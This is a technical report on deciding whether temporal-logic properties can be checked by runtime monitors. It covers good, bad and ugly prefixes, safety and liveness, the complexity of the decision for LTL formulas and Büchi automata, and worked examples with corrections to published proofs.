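# Deciding whether a temporal property can be monitored at runtime, and what the decision costs

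## What it means for a temporal property to be monitorable

In runtime verification, a program called a monitor checks a running system against a formal requirement. The monitor reads the system's events in order and reports a verdict once they settle whether the requirement holds. Model checking, the better-known alternative, examines every possible run in advance and needs a complete model of the system. A monitor needs no model, so it also works on black boxes, but it checks only the run that actually happens, and at any moment it can use only the finite part of that run that has occurred so far.

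This limit matters because many requirements concern a whole run, and servers, controllers and operating systems have no planned last step. One such requirement is that every request eventually gets an answer. No finite sequence of events can show that it has been violated or satisfied, because an outstanding request may still be answered and a future request may never be. A monitor for this requirement would run for the life of the system without reporting anything.

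Requirements on which a monitor can never reach a verdict are common. In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011) generated monitors for 97 formulas from a public collection of specifications. For 43 of them (44 elsewhere in the article), the monitor was a single state that always output "inconclusive". Monitorability is the formal condition that rules out a monitor reaching a point after which no verdict is possible, and an engineer would like to test a requirement for it before deployment.

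### Runs, formulas and automata

Let AP be a finite set of atomic propositions, which are facts that are true or false at each step of the system, such as request, answer, done and bad. The subsets of AP are the letters of an alphabet Σ. A run is an infinite word a₀a₁a₂… over Σ, where aᵢ is the set of propositions true at step i. For example, the run {request} ∅ {answer} ∅ ∅ ∅ … has a request at the start, an answer two steps later and nothing after that. At any point, the monitor has read a finite word that is a prefix of the run. A property is a set of infinite words, namely the runs that meet the requirement.

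Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, is the usual notation for such properties. Its formulas combine propositions with "not" (¬), "or" (∨) and two temporal operators, X (next) and U (until). A formula is true or false at each position i of a run:

- p is true at i if the letter aᵢ contains p.
- Xφ is true at i if φ is true at i + 1.
- φ U ψ is true at i if ψ is true at some position k ≥ i and φ is true at every position from i up to, but not including, k.

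The two abbreviations most used in practice are Fφ (eventually φ), which stands for true U φ, and Gφ (always φ), which stands for ¬F¬φ. A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0. The formula φ U ψ requires ψ to hold at some point, so a run on which φ stays true forever and ψ never holds violates it.

Bauer and colleagues illustrate the notation with an example from C++. A C++ program initialises its static objects in an undefined order before its main function starts, so a thread that starts before initialisation finishes may try to use a lock that does not exist yet. The formula ¬spawn U init rules this out by requiring that no thread spawns until initialisation has finished.

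The second way to describe a property is a Büchi automaton, a finite graph whose edges are labeled with letters. Some of its states are initial and some are accepting. The automaton accepts an infinite word if some path labeled with that word starts in an initial state and visits an accepting state infinitely often. In a nondeterministic Büchi automaton (NBA), a state may have several outgoing edges with the same letter, so a word can have many paths. A deterministic Büchi automaton (DBA) has one initial state and at most one outgoing edge per state and letter, so each word has at most one path from the initial state.

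A DBA with two states can accept exactly the runs with infinitely many p. It moves to the accepting state after each letter that contains p and to the other state after any other letter. An NBA with two states can accept the runs on which p is true from some point onwards, written FG p in LTL. It nondeterministically chooses when to move to its accepting state, and from there it can continue only while p holds. No DBA accepts this property, so deterministic Büchi automata are less expressive than nondeterministic ones, although determinism does not reduce expressive power on finite words. The ω-regular languages are the properties that some NBA accepts. Every LTL formula describes an ω-regular language, but some ω-regular languages have no LTL formula.

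### Good, bad and ugly prefixes

A finite word u is a good prefix of a property if every infinite continuation of u satisfies the property, and a bad prefix if every infinite continuation violates it. A prefix of either kind is decided, meaning that later events cannot change the verdict, so a monitor can report the verdict at the first decided prefix and stop. For the property ¬spawn U init, the monitor outputs "inconclusive" until one of the events occurs. An init then makes the prefix good, and a spawn without an init at the same step makes it bad.

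Bauer and colleagues added the term "ugly" for a prefix u when no finite word v makes uv good or bad. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) gives the example of the word {p}{p}{p}, which is neither good nor bad for p U q but is not ugly, because adding a letter with q would make it good and adding the empty letter ∅ would make it bad. A monitor outputs "inconclusive" both after an ugly prefix and after {p}{p}{p}, but waiting can lead to a verdict only in the second case, since every extension of an ugly prefix is also ugly.

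A property is monitorable if it has no ugly prefix. Written out with its quantifiers:

for every finite word u there is a finite word v such that uv is good or uv is bad.

The word v may be empty, since u may already be decided. Bauer (2010), in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages*, traces the condition to Pnueli and Zaks, who in 2006 defined monitorability relative to a given prefix u, requiring that some extension of u be decided. The later version requires this of every u, so monitorability depends only on the property, and one can ask about it before the system has produced any events.

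The definition also assumes that the monitor reads every proposition and that every infinite word is a possible run. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, treats this as a special case of a broader notion, in which a model of the system rules out some runs and the observer may be unable to see some propositions. In that broader sense, a requirement can be monitorable on one system and not on another. This report covers the decision problem for the classical case, where both assumptions hold.

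Monitorability requires only that some continuation v could lead to a verdict, so a monitor may never reach one on an infinite run. This happens with p U q if p stays true and q never comes. Bauer and colleagues give a more awkward example, ((p ∨ q) U r) ∨ G p. It is monitorable because, from any undecided prefix, a letter with r leads to a good prefix and the letter ∅ leads to a bad one. But the monitor outputs "inconclusive" at every step both on the run with p forever, which satisfies the formula, and on the run with q forever, which violates it. Even someone who knew that the verdict would never come could not tell from the output whether the run satisfied the formula.

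Because the condition must hold for every u, one ugly prefix is enough to disqualify a property. Bauer's example is a ∧ X GF b: a holds at the first step, and from the second step on b holds infinitely often. If a is missing from the first letter, the monitor reports a violation at once; otherwise, every later prefix is ugly. One might still want to run the monitor for that single step, and for such cases *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) includes weak monitorability, which requires only that some prefix is not ugly. Bauer's formula is weakly monitorable but not monitorable. The complexity results discussed here concern monitorability in the strict sense.

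### Four requirements

The first requirement is G ¬bad, which means the system never enters a bad state. Any finite word in which bad occurs, such as ∅∅{bad}, is a bad prefix. No prefix is good, since a bad state can always come later. No prefix is ugly either, because appending {bad} to any prefix gives a bad prefix. The property is therefore monitorable, but the monitor can only report violations, so it never reaches a verdict if the system never enters a bad state.

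The roles of good and bad prefixes swap for F done (the system eventually finishes). The word ∅{done} is a good prefix. No prefix is bad, because done can always happen later. Any prefix u can be extended to the good prefix u{done}, so again there are no ugly prefixes, but this time the monitor can only report success.

The formula G(request → F answer) requires that every request eventually gets an answer. Appending {answer} forever to any finite word gives a run that satisfies the formula, because every request has a later answer. Appending one {request} and then ∅ forever gives a run that violates it. So no finite word is good or bad. This makes every finite word ugly, including the empty word, so a monitor can never reach a verdict on this formula.

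GF p, which requires p to hold infinitely often, fails in the same way. After any finite word, repeating {p} forever satisfies the formula and repeating ∅ forever violates it, so every finite word is ugly. More generally, changing finitely many letters at the start of a run does not affect whether it satisfies GF ψ. Any property with this feature has only ugly prefixes unless all runs satisfy it or none do.

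In both monitorable examples a single word v works for every u: {bad} in the first, {done} in the second. The definition allows v to depend on u, but Diekert, Muscholl and Walukiewicz (2015), in *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata*, prove that every monitorable ω-regular property has a deciding word, a single finite word that yields a decided prefix whatever the monitor read before it. An ω-regular property is therefore monitorable exactly when it has a deciding word.

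### Safety, co-safety and liveness

A classification older than monitorability sorts properties by the kind of evidence they admit. In a safety property, such as G ¬bad, every violating run has a bad prefix. In a co-safety property, such as F done, every satisfying run has a good prefix. The negation of a safety property is a co-safety property, and vice versa. A liveness property has no bad prefixes, which means that every finite word has some continuation that satisfies the property.

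All safety properties are monitorable. Take any u. If u is good, it is decided. If not, some continuation uw violates the property, and by safety the run uw has a bad prefix. Either that bad prefix is no longer than u, and then u itself is bad, or it has the form uv, and then v is the extension that the definition asks for. The proof for co-safety is the same with good and bad exchanged. (The solution printed in Bollig's notes begins by asking whether u is bad, and so passes over the case of a good u; beginning with good repairs it.)

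Liveness has a worse reputation among people who build monitors, and GF p and the request property show why. A liveness property has no bad prefixes, so a monitor for it can only detect good ones, and many liveness properties have none. F done, however, is both live and monitorable, because every finite word has a continuation in which done occurs. Having some good prefixes is not enough to make a property monitorable. X p ∨ GF p is live, and ∅{p} is a good prefix for it, but if p is missing from the second letter, only GF p remains and the prefix is ugly.

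| Formula | Safety | Co-safety | Liveness | Monitorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬bad | yes | no | no | yes |
| F done | no | yes | yes | yes |
| G(request → F answer) | no | no | yes | no |
| GF p | no | no | yes | no |
| ¬spawn U init | no | yes | no | yes |
| ((p ∨ q) U r) ∨ G p | no | no | no | yes |
| X p ∨ GF p | no | no | yes | no |
| a ∧ X GF b | no | no | no | no |

In the table, some live properties are monitorable and some are not, and the same is true of properties that are not live, so a test for liveness cannot replace a test for monitorability. A test for safety and co-safety cannot replace it either, because it would reject ((p ∨ q) U r) ∨ G p, which is monitorable.

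The class of monitorable properties is closed under conjunction and negation. If φ and ψ are monitorable, any finite prefix u can be extended until φ is decided, and then further until ψ is decided, which also decides φ ∧ ψ. Negation swaps good and bad prefixes, so ¬φ is monitorable whenever φ is. Since safety and co-safety properties are monitorable, so is every Boolean combination of them.

Monitorability guarantees that a verdict always remains possible, but not that the verdict will concern the part of the requirement that somebody cared about. Consider GF p ∧ G ¬bad. Appending the letter {bad} to any prefix u produces a bad prefix, so the conjunction is monitorable, although GF p alone has only ugly prefixes. The monitor can detect bad but can never reach a verdict about GF p. Diekert and colleagues make the general point with an alphabet that contains a letter no legitimate run uses.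 Any property then becomes monitorable, by a monitor that waits for the forbidden letter. An engineer with a long conjunction would therefore do well to test the conjuncts one by one.

### The decision problem

An algorithm for deciding monitorability takes a description of an ω-regular property and determines whether for every finite word u there is a finite word v such that uv is good or bad. The description is an LTL formula, an NBA or a DBA. The answer depends only on the property, but the time and memory needed to find it depend on the description, because complexity theory measures these resources against the length of the input.

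The two complexity classes that matter most for this problem are PSPACE and EXPSPACE. PSPACE contains the problems that can be solved with memory polynomial in the input length, though the running time may still be exponential. EXPSPACE allows exponential memory, 2 to the power of a polynomial. It is strictly larger than PSPACE, and some problems in it provably require exponential memory. An algorithm for either class may also guess, because by Savitch's theorem we can convert a guessing algorithm into an ordinary one by squaring the memory.

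Reductions are used to compare the difficulty of problems. A reduction from A to B is a polynomial-time procedure that turns any instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer, so an algorithm for B can also be used to solve A. (For these two classes, the instance of B may instead always have the opposite answer, because the algorithm can flip it at the end.) A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. PSPACE-complete problems are therefore the hardest in PSPACE, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them.

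Testing whether an LTL formula is monitorable is PSPACE-hard. The proof reduces from a PSPACE-complete problem, deciding whether some non-empty finite word satisfies a given LTL formula χ when time stops at the word's last letter. The reduction adds a new proposition, end, and builds a formula over infinite runs that requires χ to hold on the stretch before the first end, end to occur, and GF p to hold. If no finite word satisfies χ, no run satisfies the new formula, so every prefix is bad and the formula is monitorable. If some word u satisfies χ, then only GF p remains open after u{end}. No finite continuation can settle GF p, so u{end} is ugly and the formula is not monitorable.

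Bauer reaches the same conclusion with a shorter reduction that does not quite work. It reduces from satisfiability over infinite runs by mapping φ to G a ∨ GF(a′ ∧ φ), where a′ is new, and claims that the result is monitorable exactly when φ is unsatisfiable. The formula p ∧ X G ¬p is a counterexample. It is satisfiable, but it holds at no more than one position of any run, the last one with p. The second disjunct is therefore false on every run, which leaves G a, a monitorable formula. The hardness result still holds because it can be proved with the end marker.

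Hardness gives a lower bound on the complexity. An upper bound is difficult to establish for LTL because formulas can be exponentially shorter than equivalent automata. For example, one formula describes the runs whose first n letters agree with the next n letters on whether p is true. It is a conjunction of n equivalences, which state that p holds at position i exactly when it holds at position n + i, for each i from 0 to n − 1. The two positions are written with i and n + i copies of X. For n = 20, the formula has about 860 symbols, not counting brackets.

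An NBA for the same property needs at least 2ⁿ states (more than a million for n = 20), because it needs a different state after each possible first block. Suppose it accepts a run that begins with xx and another that begins with yy, where x and y are different blocks and the continuation is the same. If the two accepting paths were in the same state after the first block, the NBA could follow one path for x and switch to the other for y. It would then accept a run that begins with xy, which it should reject.

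Bauer and colleagues note that the standard translation from LTL produces an NBA at most exponentially larger than the formula. Translating a formula and then running an algorithm that uses polynomial memory in the size of the NBA therefore takes up to exponential memory in the length of the formula. Published results for LTL contradict each other on whether a cleverer method can avoid this. In a DBA, each finite word leads to at most one state, and that state determines which continuations are accepted. With an NBA, the algorithm may instead have to consider a set of states after each word, and there can be exponentially many such sets.

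## Deciding by building the runtime monitor

The oldest way to decide monitorability is to build the monitor that would run alongside the system, then look for states from which it can never report a verdict. Bauer and colleagues gave the construction, and Bauer later described how to search the result. For an LTL formula φ, the whole procedure has six steps:

1. Translate φ into an NBA, and translate ¬φ into a second NBA.
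2. In each NBA, delete every state from which the automaton accepts no infinite word.
3. For a finite word u, let S(u) be the set of states that u can lead to in the NBA for φ, and T(u) the corresponding set in the NBA for ¬φ. Both sets can be updated letter by letter.
4. Build a graph whose nodes are the pairs (S(u), T(u)) for all finite words u, with one outgoing edge per letter.
5. Label a pair bad if its first set is empty, good if its second set is empty, and undecided otherwise.
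6. Search for an undecided pair from which no path leads to a good or bad pair. The formula is monitorable exactly when no such pair exists.

### Why the labels are correct

Complementing an NBA is expensive, but step 1 avoids it by negating the formula before the translation.

Step 2 must find the states that accept some infinite word, which are exactly those that can reach a cycle containing an accepting state. Standard graph algorithms do this in time linear in the size of the NBA. Skipping this step would make the labels wrong. Kupferman and Vardi (2010) discuss the formula G(p ∨ (Xq ∧ X¬q)) in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, first published in 2001. No letter can satisfy both q and ¬q, so the formula is equivalent to G p, and a single letter without p is already a bad prefix. But a translation may produce a state that requires both q and ¬q of the next letter. If that state stays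 in the automaton, S(u) becomes empty one event late. A state that accepts no infinite word but has a loop on every letter is worse, because S(u) then never becomes empty, and step 6 may find a trap that does not exist.

After step 2, S(u) is non-empty exactly when some infinite continuation of u satisfies φ. If S(u) contains a state s, the NBA accepts some infinite word w from s, so uw satisfies φ. Conversely, if uw satisfies φ, the NBA has an accepting path for uw. Step 2 deleted no state on this path, because the NBA accepts the rest of the word from each one, so the state reached after u is in S(u). So u is bad exactly when S(u) is empty. The same argument for ¬φ shows that u is good exactly when T(u) is empty. S(u) and T(u) cannot both be empty, because every continuation satisfies either φ or ¬φ.

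Steps 3 and 4 are the subset construction, the usual way to make an automaton on finite words deterministic. It is enough here because the monitor only has to classify finite words, though it does not work for Büchi automata in general. Bauer and colleagues finally merge equivalent states to get the smallest deterministic machine that outputs the correct verdict after every finite word. The decision procedure can skip the merging.

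Bauer uses the name ?-traps for the pairs sought in step 6, after the output "?" for an inconclusive verdict. The simplest way to find them is to follow the edges backwards from the good and bad pairs. Any pair that this search does not reach is a trap. Each finite word leads to exactly one pair, which determines the verdicts on all the word's continuations, so a word is ugly exactly when it leads to a trap.

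### The trap in a ∧ X(GF b)

One NBA for Bauer's example a ∧ X(GF b) has the initial state s₀ and two other states, s₁ and s₂. From s₀, letters containing a lead to s₁, and other letters have no edge. From both s₁ and s₂, letters containing b lead to s₂ and letters without b lead to s₁. Only s₂ is accepting, so b must occur infinitely often after the first step.

The negation is equivalent to ¬a ∨ X(FG ¬b), and an NBA for it has four states:

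- From the initial state t₀, letters without a lead to t₃ and letters with a lead to t₁.
- State t₃ is accepting and loops on every letter, because a run without a at the first step has already violated the original formula.
- State t₁ loops on every letter, and letters without b can also lead from it to t₂.
- State t₂ is accepting and loops only on letters without b. The automaton moves there when it guesses that b will never occur again.

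Every state in both automata accepts some infinite word, so step 2 deletes nothing. Starting from ({s₀}, {t₀}), the construction produces five pairs:

| Pair | Label | Next pair |
|---|---|---|
| ({s₀}, {t₀}) | undecided | with a: ({s₁}, {t₁}); without a: (∅, {t₃}) |
| (∅, {t₃}) | bad | always (∅, {t₃}) |
| ({s₁}, {t₁}) | undecided | with b: ({s₂}, {t₁}); without b: ({s₁}, {t₁, t₂}) |
| ({s₂}, {t₁}) | undecided | with b: ({s₂}, {t₁}); without b: ({s₁}, {t₁, t₂}) |
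| ({s₁}, {t₁, t₂}) | undecided | with b: ({s₂}, {t₁}); without b: ({s₁}, {t₁, t₂}) |

The backward search from the bad pair reaches only the initial pair. The other three undecided pairs lead only to one another, so all three are traps, and the formula is not monitorable. Any word that starts with the letter a leads to one of these traps. Neither set can become empty after that, because s₁ and s₂ have an edge for every letter and t₁ always loops.

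Merging equivalent states turns the three traps into one. The minimal monitor therefore has three states: the start, the bad state and the trap.

### Losing both verdicts on the same prefix

*On monitoring linear temporal properties* (Havelund and Peled, 2023) divides the search into two parts. One machine tracks only T(u) and reports a good verdict when this set becomes empty. A backward search finds all sets from which the empty set can never be reached, and the algorithm merges them into a single state, called "good lost" here. A second machine tracks S(u) and has a corresponding state, "bad lost". The algorithm then runs both machines on the same input. The property is non-monitorable exactly when some word takes the first machine to "good lost" and the second to "bad lost".

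The divided version also helps at runtime, because the monitor can report which verdicts are still possible. Havelund and Peled consider p ∨ (¬q U (p ∧ GF r)). If p holds at the first step, the prefix is good, and if q comes before any p, the prefix is bad. After ∅{p}, whether the property holds depends only on GF r, and both machines are in their "lost" states, so an engineer can switch the monitor off. If the machines are in these two states from the start, as they are for GF p, monitoring gives no information.

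Havelund and Peled warn that it is not enough to check separately whether each machine can reach its "lost" state, since different words may be responsible. Their example, in the notation used above, is

G ¬(p ∧ r) ∧ ((¬p U (r ∧ F q)) ∨ (¬r U (p ∧ G q))).

They intend p and r to compete: if r comes first, only a good verdict should remain possible, and if p comes first, only a bad one. The formula as printed does not behave this way. A later letter with both p and r would violate the first conjunct, so no prefix is ever good. Moving the restriction inside the two alternatives repairs the example:

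(¬p U (r ∧ ¬p ∧ F q)) ∨ (¬r U (p ∧ ¬r ∧ G q)).

The possible verdicts depend on the first letter that contains p or r. If it contains both, both alternatives fail and the prefix is bad. If it contains r but not p, the second alternative fails, and the first requires only that q occur at this step or later. A bad verdict is no longer possible, but a letter with q always leads to a good one. If it contains p but not r, the first alternative fails, and the second requires q to hold forever from some point on. A good verdict is no longer possible, but a letter with r and without q makes the prefix bad, unless it was bad already.

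The repaired formula is therefore monitorable. After the word {p}, no good verdict is reachable, and after the word {r}, no bad verdict is reachable, but no word rules out both. Checking for good and bad verdicts separately would wrongly reject the formula, because each check would find a word that rules out its verdict.

### How large the monitor can become

For a formula of length m, the translation in step 1 can produce NBAs with up to 2^(cm) states, where c is a constant. A set of k states has 2^k subsets, or about 10³⁰¹ when k is 1,000, so tracking subsets can produce up to 2^(2^(cm)) of them. Forming pairs at most squares this number, which can be accounted for by increasing c. The monitor's size is therefore at most doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

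This is only an upper bound. Many subsets may be unreachable, and merging equivalent states may remove many of the others. Kupferman and Vardi describe a family of formulas for which neither effect helps enough. The runs use four symbols, 0, 1, # and &. Before the &, a run lists blocks of n bits, separated by #. One more block follows the &, and the formula requires this block to be in the list. With Xⁱ for i copies of X, the formula is

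(¬& U (& ∧ XG ¬&)) ∧ F(# ∧ F & ∧ Xⁿ⁺¹ # ∧ C₁ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ),

where Cᵢ is (Xⁱ 0 ∧ G(& → Xⁱ 0)) ∨ (Xⁱ 1 ∧ G(& → Xⁱ 1)).

The first part requires exactly one &. The second part requires a # that starts a matching block, where Cᵢ compares the i-th bit after this # with the i-th bit after the &. Kupferman and Vardi wrote the formula for finite words, without F &, which infinite runs require. Without F &, a # after the & would automatically satisfy every condition of the form G(& → …), so any block between two later # symbols would count as a match.

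The 2ⁿ possible blocks form 2^(2ⁿ) different sets. If the words x and y list different sets, some block w belongs to only one of those sets, say the one that x lists. The prefix x&w is undecided, because the run satisfies the formula if no second & follows and violates it otherwise. The prefix y&w is bad. Since the same block w leads to different outputs, the monitor must be in different states after x& and y&. It therefore needs at least 2^(2ⁿ) states, which is more than four billion for n = 5.

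Nondeterminism does not help either. Kupferman and Vardi show this with a variant in which a run also satisfies the requirement if no complete block follows the first &. Once all 2ⁿ blocks have appeared, the & alone makes the prefix good. For each set of blocks, a nondeterministic automaton that accepts exactly the good prefixes must therefore accept a word that lists the set, then the remaining blocks, and then &. As in the earlier argument about two equal blocks, the accepting paths for two different sets cannot be in the same state just after the sets have been listed. Otherwise, the automaton could switch between the paths and accept a word that omits a block. It therefore needs a different state for each of the 2^(2ⁿ) sets.

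The length of the formulas grows roughly as n², because Cᵢ contains 4i copies of X. Kupferman and Vardi thus prove a lower bound of 2^(2^(c√m)), where m is the formula's length and c is some positive constant. Bauer and colleagues credit them with a stronger bound that has m in place of √m. Orna Kupferman and Adin Rosenberg later used more compact formulas to prove a bound of the stronger form for translating LTL into deterministic automata. Tourneur and Duret-Lutz (2017) corrected both of Kupferman and Rosenberg's published formula families before adding them to Spot, a software library for LTL and ω-automata.

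### The monitor, the update and the search

The doubly exponential bound applies to a monitor written out in full. Running a monitor takes much less time and memory, because a program can store the two NBAs and the current sets S(u) and T(u), and compute the next sets when an event arrives. Bauer and colleagues implemented their monitors this way. Neither set can be larger than its NBA, so each update takes at most exponential time and memory in the length of the formula.

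The block formulas show that a full monitor can be too large to build even when a program can check the same property in modest memory. For n = 20, the formula has about 1,160 symbols, not counting brackets, and the full monitor has at least 2^1,048,576 states. A program written for this property can use one bit per possible block to record whether it has appeared, which takes 2²⁰ bits, or 128 kibibytes. Any such program needs at least 2ⁿ bits because it must be able to distinguish 2^(2ⁿ) situations when the & arrives, so even a single update can require memory exponential in n.

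Storing alternating automata instead of NBAs could save more space. These automata, which can require several paths to accept at once, need only about as many states as the formula has subformulas. Bauer and colleagues reject them because the monitor would have to test during the run whether a state accepts any word. This test is PSPACE-complete for alternating automata, whereas for an NBA it takes linear time and can be done in advance.

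Updating the monitor requires only the next letter, but searching for a trap requires considering every possible continuation. Havelund and Peled consider repeating this search after every event, but each event would then take doubly exponential time, which they call "hardly reasonable". They prefer to build the two machines with their "lost" states before deployment, so that each update still takes exponential time.

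| Task | Worst case for a formula of length m | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Writing out the monitor | doubly exponential size | once, in advance |
| Updating the two sets | exponential time and memory | at every event |
| Searching a finished monitor for a trap | linear time in the size of the monitor | once, in advance |

Checking only whether a formula is monitorable requires no updates. Havelund and Peled argue that the doubly exponential complexity may be acceptable for this check, because it runs offline and the formulas are often short.

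Exponential memory is enough for the decision, because a single pair of sets fits into it and a search can generate further pairs as needed. Bauer puts the procedure's memory requirement at doubly exponential too, but that holds only if the algorithm stores the whole monitor. If the input is an NBA, generating pairs as needed takes only polynomial memory.

When the input is an NBA, step 1 also has no formula to negate. Bauer proposes complementing the automaton, which can make it exponentially larger. Diekert and colleagues avoid the second automaton by tracking only the set S(u) and calling u good if the NBA, started from the states in S(u), accepts every infinite word. For an NBA with k states, this gives a monitor with at most 2^k states. But testing whether an NBA accepts every word is PSPACE-complete, while testing whether it accepts at least one word takes linear time.

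### When the answer is easier than the monitor

The block formulas need enormous monitors, but it is easy to see that they are monitorable. A second & always violates them, so && is a deciding word for every n.

Diekert and colleagues give an even simpler case, the property that a run starts with a fixed word w. The first |w| letters decide it, where |w| is the length of w. A wrong letter makes the prefix bad, and the last correct letter makes it good, so no prefix is ugly. The monitor must still track how much of w it has read. It needs one state for each of the |w| proper prefixes of w, including the empty word, plus a good and a bad state, for a total of |w| + 2. No two of the undecided states can merge, because the letters that complete w from the later state are too few to complete it from the earlier one.

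A smaller object is enough to decide monitorability. Diekert and colleagues consider the boundary of a property, the set of runs that never reach a decided prefix. A prefix u is ugly exactly when every run that starts with u lies in the boundary. Given a DBA for the boundary, the property is monitorable exactly when no reachable state accepts every infinite word. For the property "starts with w", the boundary is empty, and a DBA with one state and no edges recognizes it.

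A monitor that misses some verdicts can still show that a property is monitorable. Consider the property that a run over the letters a and b starts with n copies of a followed by ba, and never contains bb. A monitor that reports every verdict as early as possible needs more than n states, because it has to count the initial letters. Diekert and colleagues point to a three-state monitor that reports a violation only when it reads bb. It misses some violations, for instance when a run starts with too few copies of a and never contains bb. But bb is a deciding word, so this monitor is enough to prove that the property is monitorable for every n.

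## Büchi automata as input: polynomial time if deterministic, PSPACE-complete if not

After reading a finite prefix, a deterministic Büchi automaton (DBA) is in a single state, which determines the continuations that satisfy the property. Bauer uses this to decide monitorability in polynomial time. The same idea works for a nondeterministic Büchi automaton (NBA) with sets of states in place of single states, but the problem becomes PSPACE-complete.

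### The test for deterministic automata

The algorithm first completes the DBA by adding a trap, a new non-accepting state that loops on every letter. Wherever a state has no edge for some letter, the algorithm adds an edge from that state to the trap. The accepted language stays the same because the original DBA already rejected every word whose path breaks off.

In a complete DBA, every finite word u leads to exactly one state q, and the automaton accepts uw exactly when it accepts w from q. So u is a bad prefix if q accepts nothing and a good prefix if q accepts everything. In either case, we call q decided. If some word v leads from q to a decided state, then uv is a good or bad prefix. If no such v exists, u is ugly. The property is therefore monitorable exactly when every reachable state can reach a decided state.

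Bauer's printed criterion is slightly different, and the difference can change the answer. It requires that every state can reach either the trap or a state that accepts everything. This overlooks states other than the trap that accept nothing. Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier (2010), in *What can You Verify and Enforce at Runtime?*, give an automaton that shows the problem, although they use it for another purpose. Its letters are the events req (a request), ack (an acknowledgment) and oth (anything else). The requirement is that every request gets an acknowledgment and that no second request arrives before it. There are three states:

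- State 1 is initial and accepting. A req leads to state 2, and the other letters loop.
- State 2 is waiting for an acknowledgment. An ack leads back to state 1, a second req leads to state 3, and oth loops.
- State 3 loops on every letter.

State 3 accepts nothing, and the word req req leads to it from every state, so the property is monitorable. But the automaton is already complete, so no edge leads to the added trap, and no state accepts everything. Bauer's criterion, read literally, therefore rejects the property. If we delete state 3 and complete the automaton again, the trap takes its place and the criterion gives the right answer, although the property has not changed. Merging all states that accept nothing into the trap before applying the criterion fixes this. The algorithm should also remove unreachable states, which don't affect the property but could fail the test.

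If we drop the ban on a second request, state 3 disappears and req loops on state 2. Neither remaining state is decided, so the test correctly rejects the familiar request property.

### Finding the decided states

A state accepts nothing exactly when it cannot reach a cycle containing an accepting state, and the linear-time search used for NBAs finds such states here too.

Testing whether a state accepts everything is PSPACE-complete for NBAs, but it takes polynomial time for a complete DBA because each word has only one path. The DBA rejects a word if this path eventually stays among the non-accepting states. Since there are finitely many of them, the path must complete a cycle there. Conversely, if a state q can reach a cycle of non-accepting states, the DBA rejects, from q, any word that leads to the cycle and then follows it forever. So q accepts everything exactly when it cannot reach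 such a cycle. To find the states that can reach one, the algorithm deletes the accepting states, looks for cycles in what remains, and searches backwards from them in the full automaton.

Bauer instead complements the automaton and checks whether the complement accepts nothing. Kurshan (1987) showed how to complement a DBA with n states using only 2n states, where the best earlier construction had O(2^(4n²)). The new automaton is built from two copies of the DBA. It starts in the first copy, where no state is accepting, and can move at any point to the second, which keeps only the DBA's non-accepting states and makes them all accepting. If the DBA's path visits an accepting state after the move, the new automaton's path breaks off. The new automaton therefore has an accepting path exactly when the DBA's path visits accepting states only finitely often.

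Bauer calls the complement automaton a DBA, which is not correct in general. For example, a DBA can accept "p holds infinitely often", but none can accept its complement, FG ¬p. *AGV 4.2 -- Complementation of deterministic Büchi Automata*, notes on a course by Bernd Finkbeiner, contrasts the construction with the one for finite words, where swapping accepting and non-accepting states is enough. For infinite words, the construction introduces nondeterminism. Bauer's error does not affect the argument here, because testing whether a Büchi automaton accepts nothing takes linear time whether or not it is deterministic.

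Bauer repeats the search for every state, which still takes polynomial time. A faster method finds all decided states once and then runs a single backward search from them, which takes time linear in the number of edges. The number of edges can be large if the automaton has a separate edge for each letter, since k propositions give 2ᵏ letters. With ten propositions, a complete DBA then has 1,024 edges per state.

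### A four-state example

Diekert and colleagues describe a property over the letters a, b, c and d. A run satisfies it if d never occurs and, in addition, c occurs at least once or a occurs infinitely often. The following DBA accepts it, with state 0 as the initial state:

| State | Accepting | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 1 | 0 | 2 | trap |
| 1 | yes | 1 | 0 | 2 | trap |
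| 2 | yes | 2 | 2 | 2 | trap |
| trap | no | trap | trap | trap | trap |

States 0, 1 and 2 can all reach a cycle with an accepting state, so only the trap accepts nothing. The cycles without accepting states are the b-loop on state 0 and the loops on the trap. Every state can reach one of them, so no state accepts everything. The trap is therefore the only decided state. The letter d leads to it from every state, so the property is monitorable.

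If d is not in the alphabet, the trap is unreachable, and state 2 accepts everything because no letter leads out of it. States 0 and 1 are still undecided, since reading b forever leads to rejection and reading a forever leads to acceptance. The property is still monitorable because c leads to state 2, but the monitor can now report only success, where before it could report only violations. If c is removed too, only states 0 and 1 remain. Both are undecided, so the resulting property, "infinitely many a", is not monitorable. The algorithm therefore needs the alphabet as well as the edges, since a missing edge matters only if its letter can occur.

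When the test succeeds, it also provides a monitor. Diekert and colleagues merge all states from which the automaton accepts nothing into one state, and all states from which it accepts everything into another. The resulting automaton still accepts the property, and a monitor can report a verdict as soon as it enters one of the merged states. So a complete DBA with n states gives a monitor with at most n states.

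A deciding word is also easy to extract. If there are k undecided states, each can reach a decided state in at most k letters, because a shortest path does not visit an undecided state twice. The construction starts with the empty word and goes through the undecided states in turn. If the current word does not take a state to a decided one, the construction extends it by a shortest word that does. Later extensions do not affect the states already handled, because a decided state stays decided whatever follows. The final word has at most k² letters and leads from every state to a decided one. Diekert and colleagues prove the corresponding bound of (n − 1)² for a monitor with n states. For the three-state request automaton, k is 2 and the bound is 4, but the two-letter word req req is enough.

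### Why this does not make LTL easy

An engineer who starts from an LTL formula has no DBA yet, and one may not exist even if the formula is monitorable. The negation of the three-state request property is monitorable, because negation preserves monitorability, but no DBA accepts it. The engineer could test the original property instead. That option isn't available for GF p ∧ FG q, since neither the formula nor its negation has a DBA.

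Splitting a property into deterministic parts can show that it is monitorable, but not that it is unmonitorable. Diekert and colleagues recall that every ω-regular language is a finite union of differences L \ K, where L and K both have DBAs. If every L and K is monitorable, so is the whole language, because monitorable languages are closed under Boolean operations. But the whole can be monitorable even when some parts are not. For example, FG p ∨ GF ¬p is monitorable because it is true on every run, since p either holds from some point on or fails infinitely often, yet neither disjunct is monitorable.

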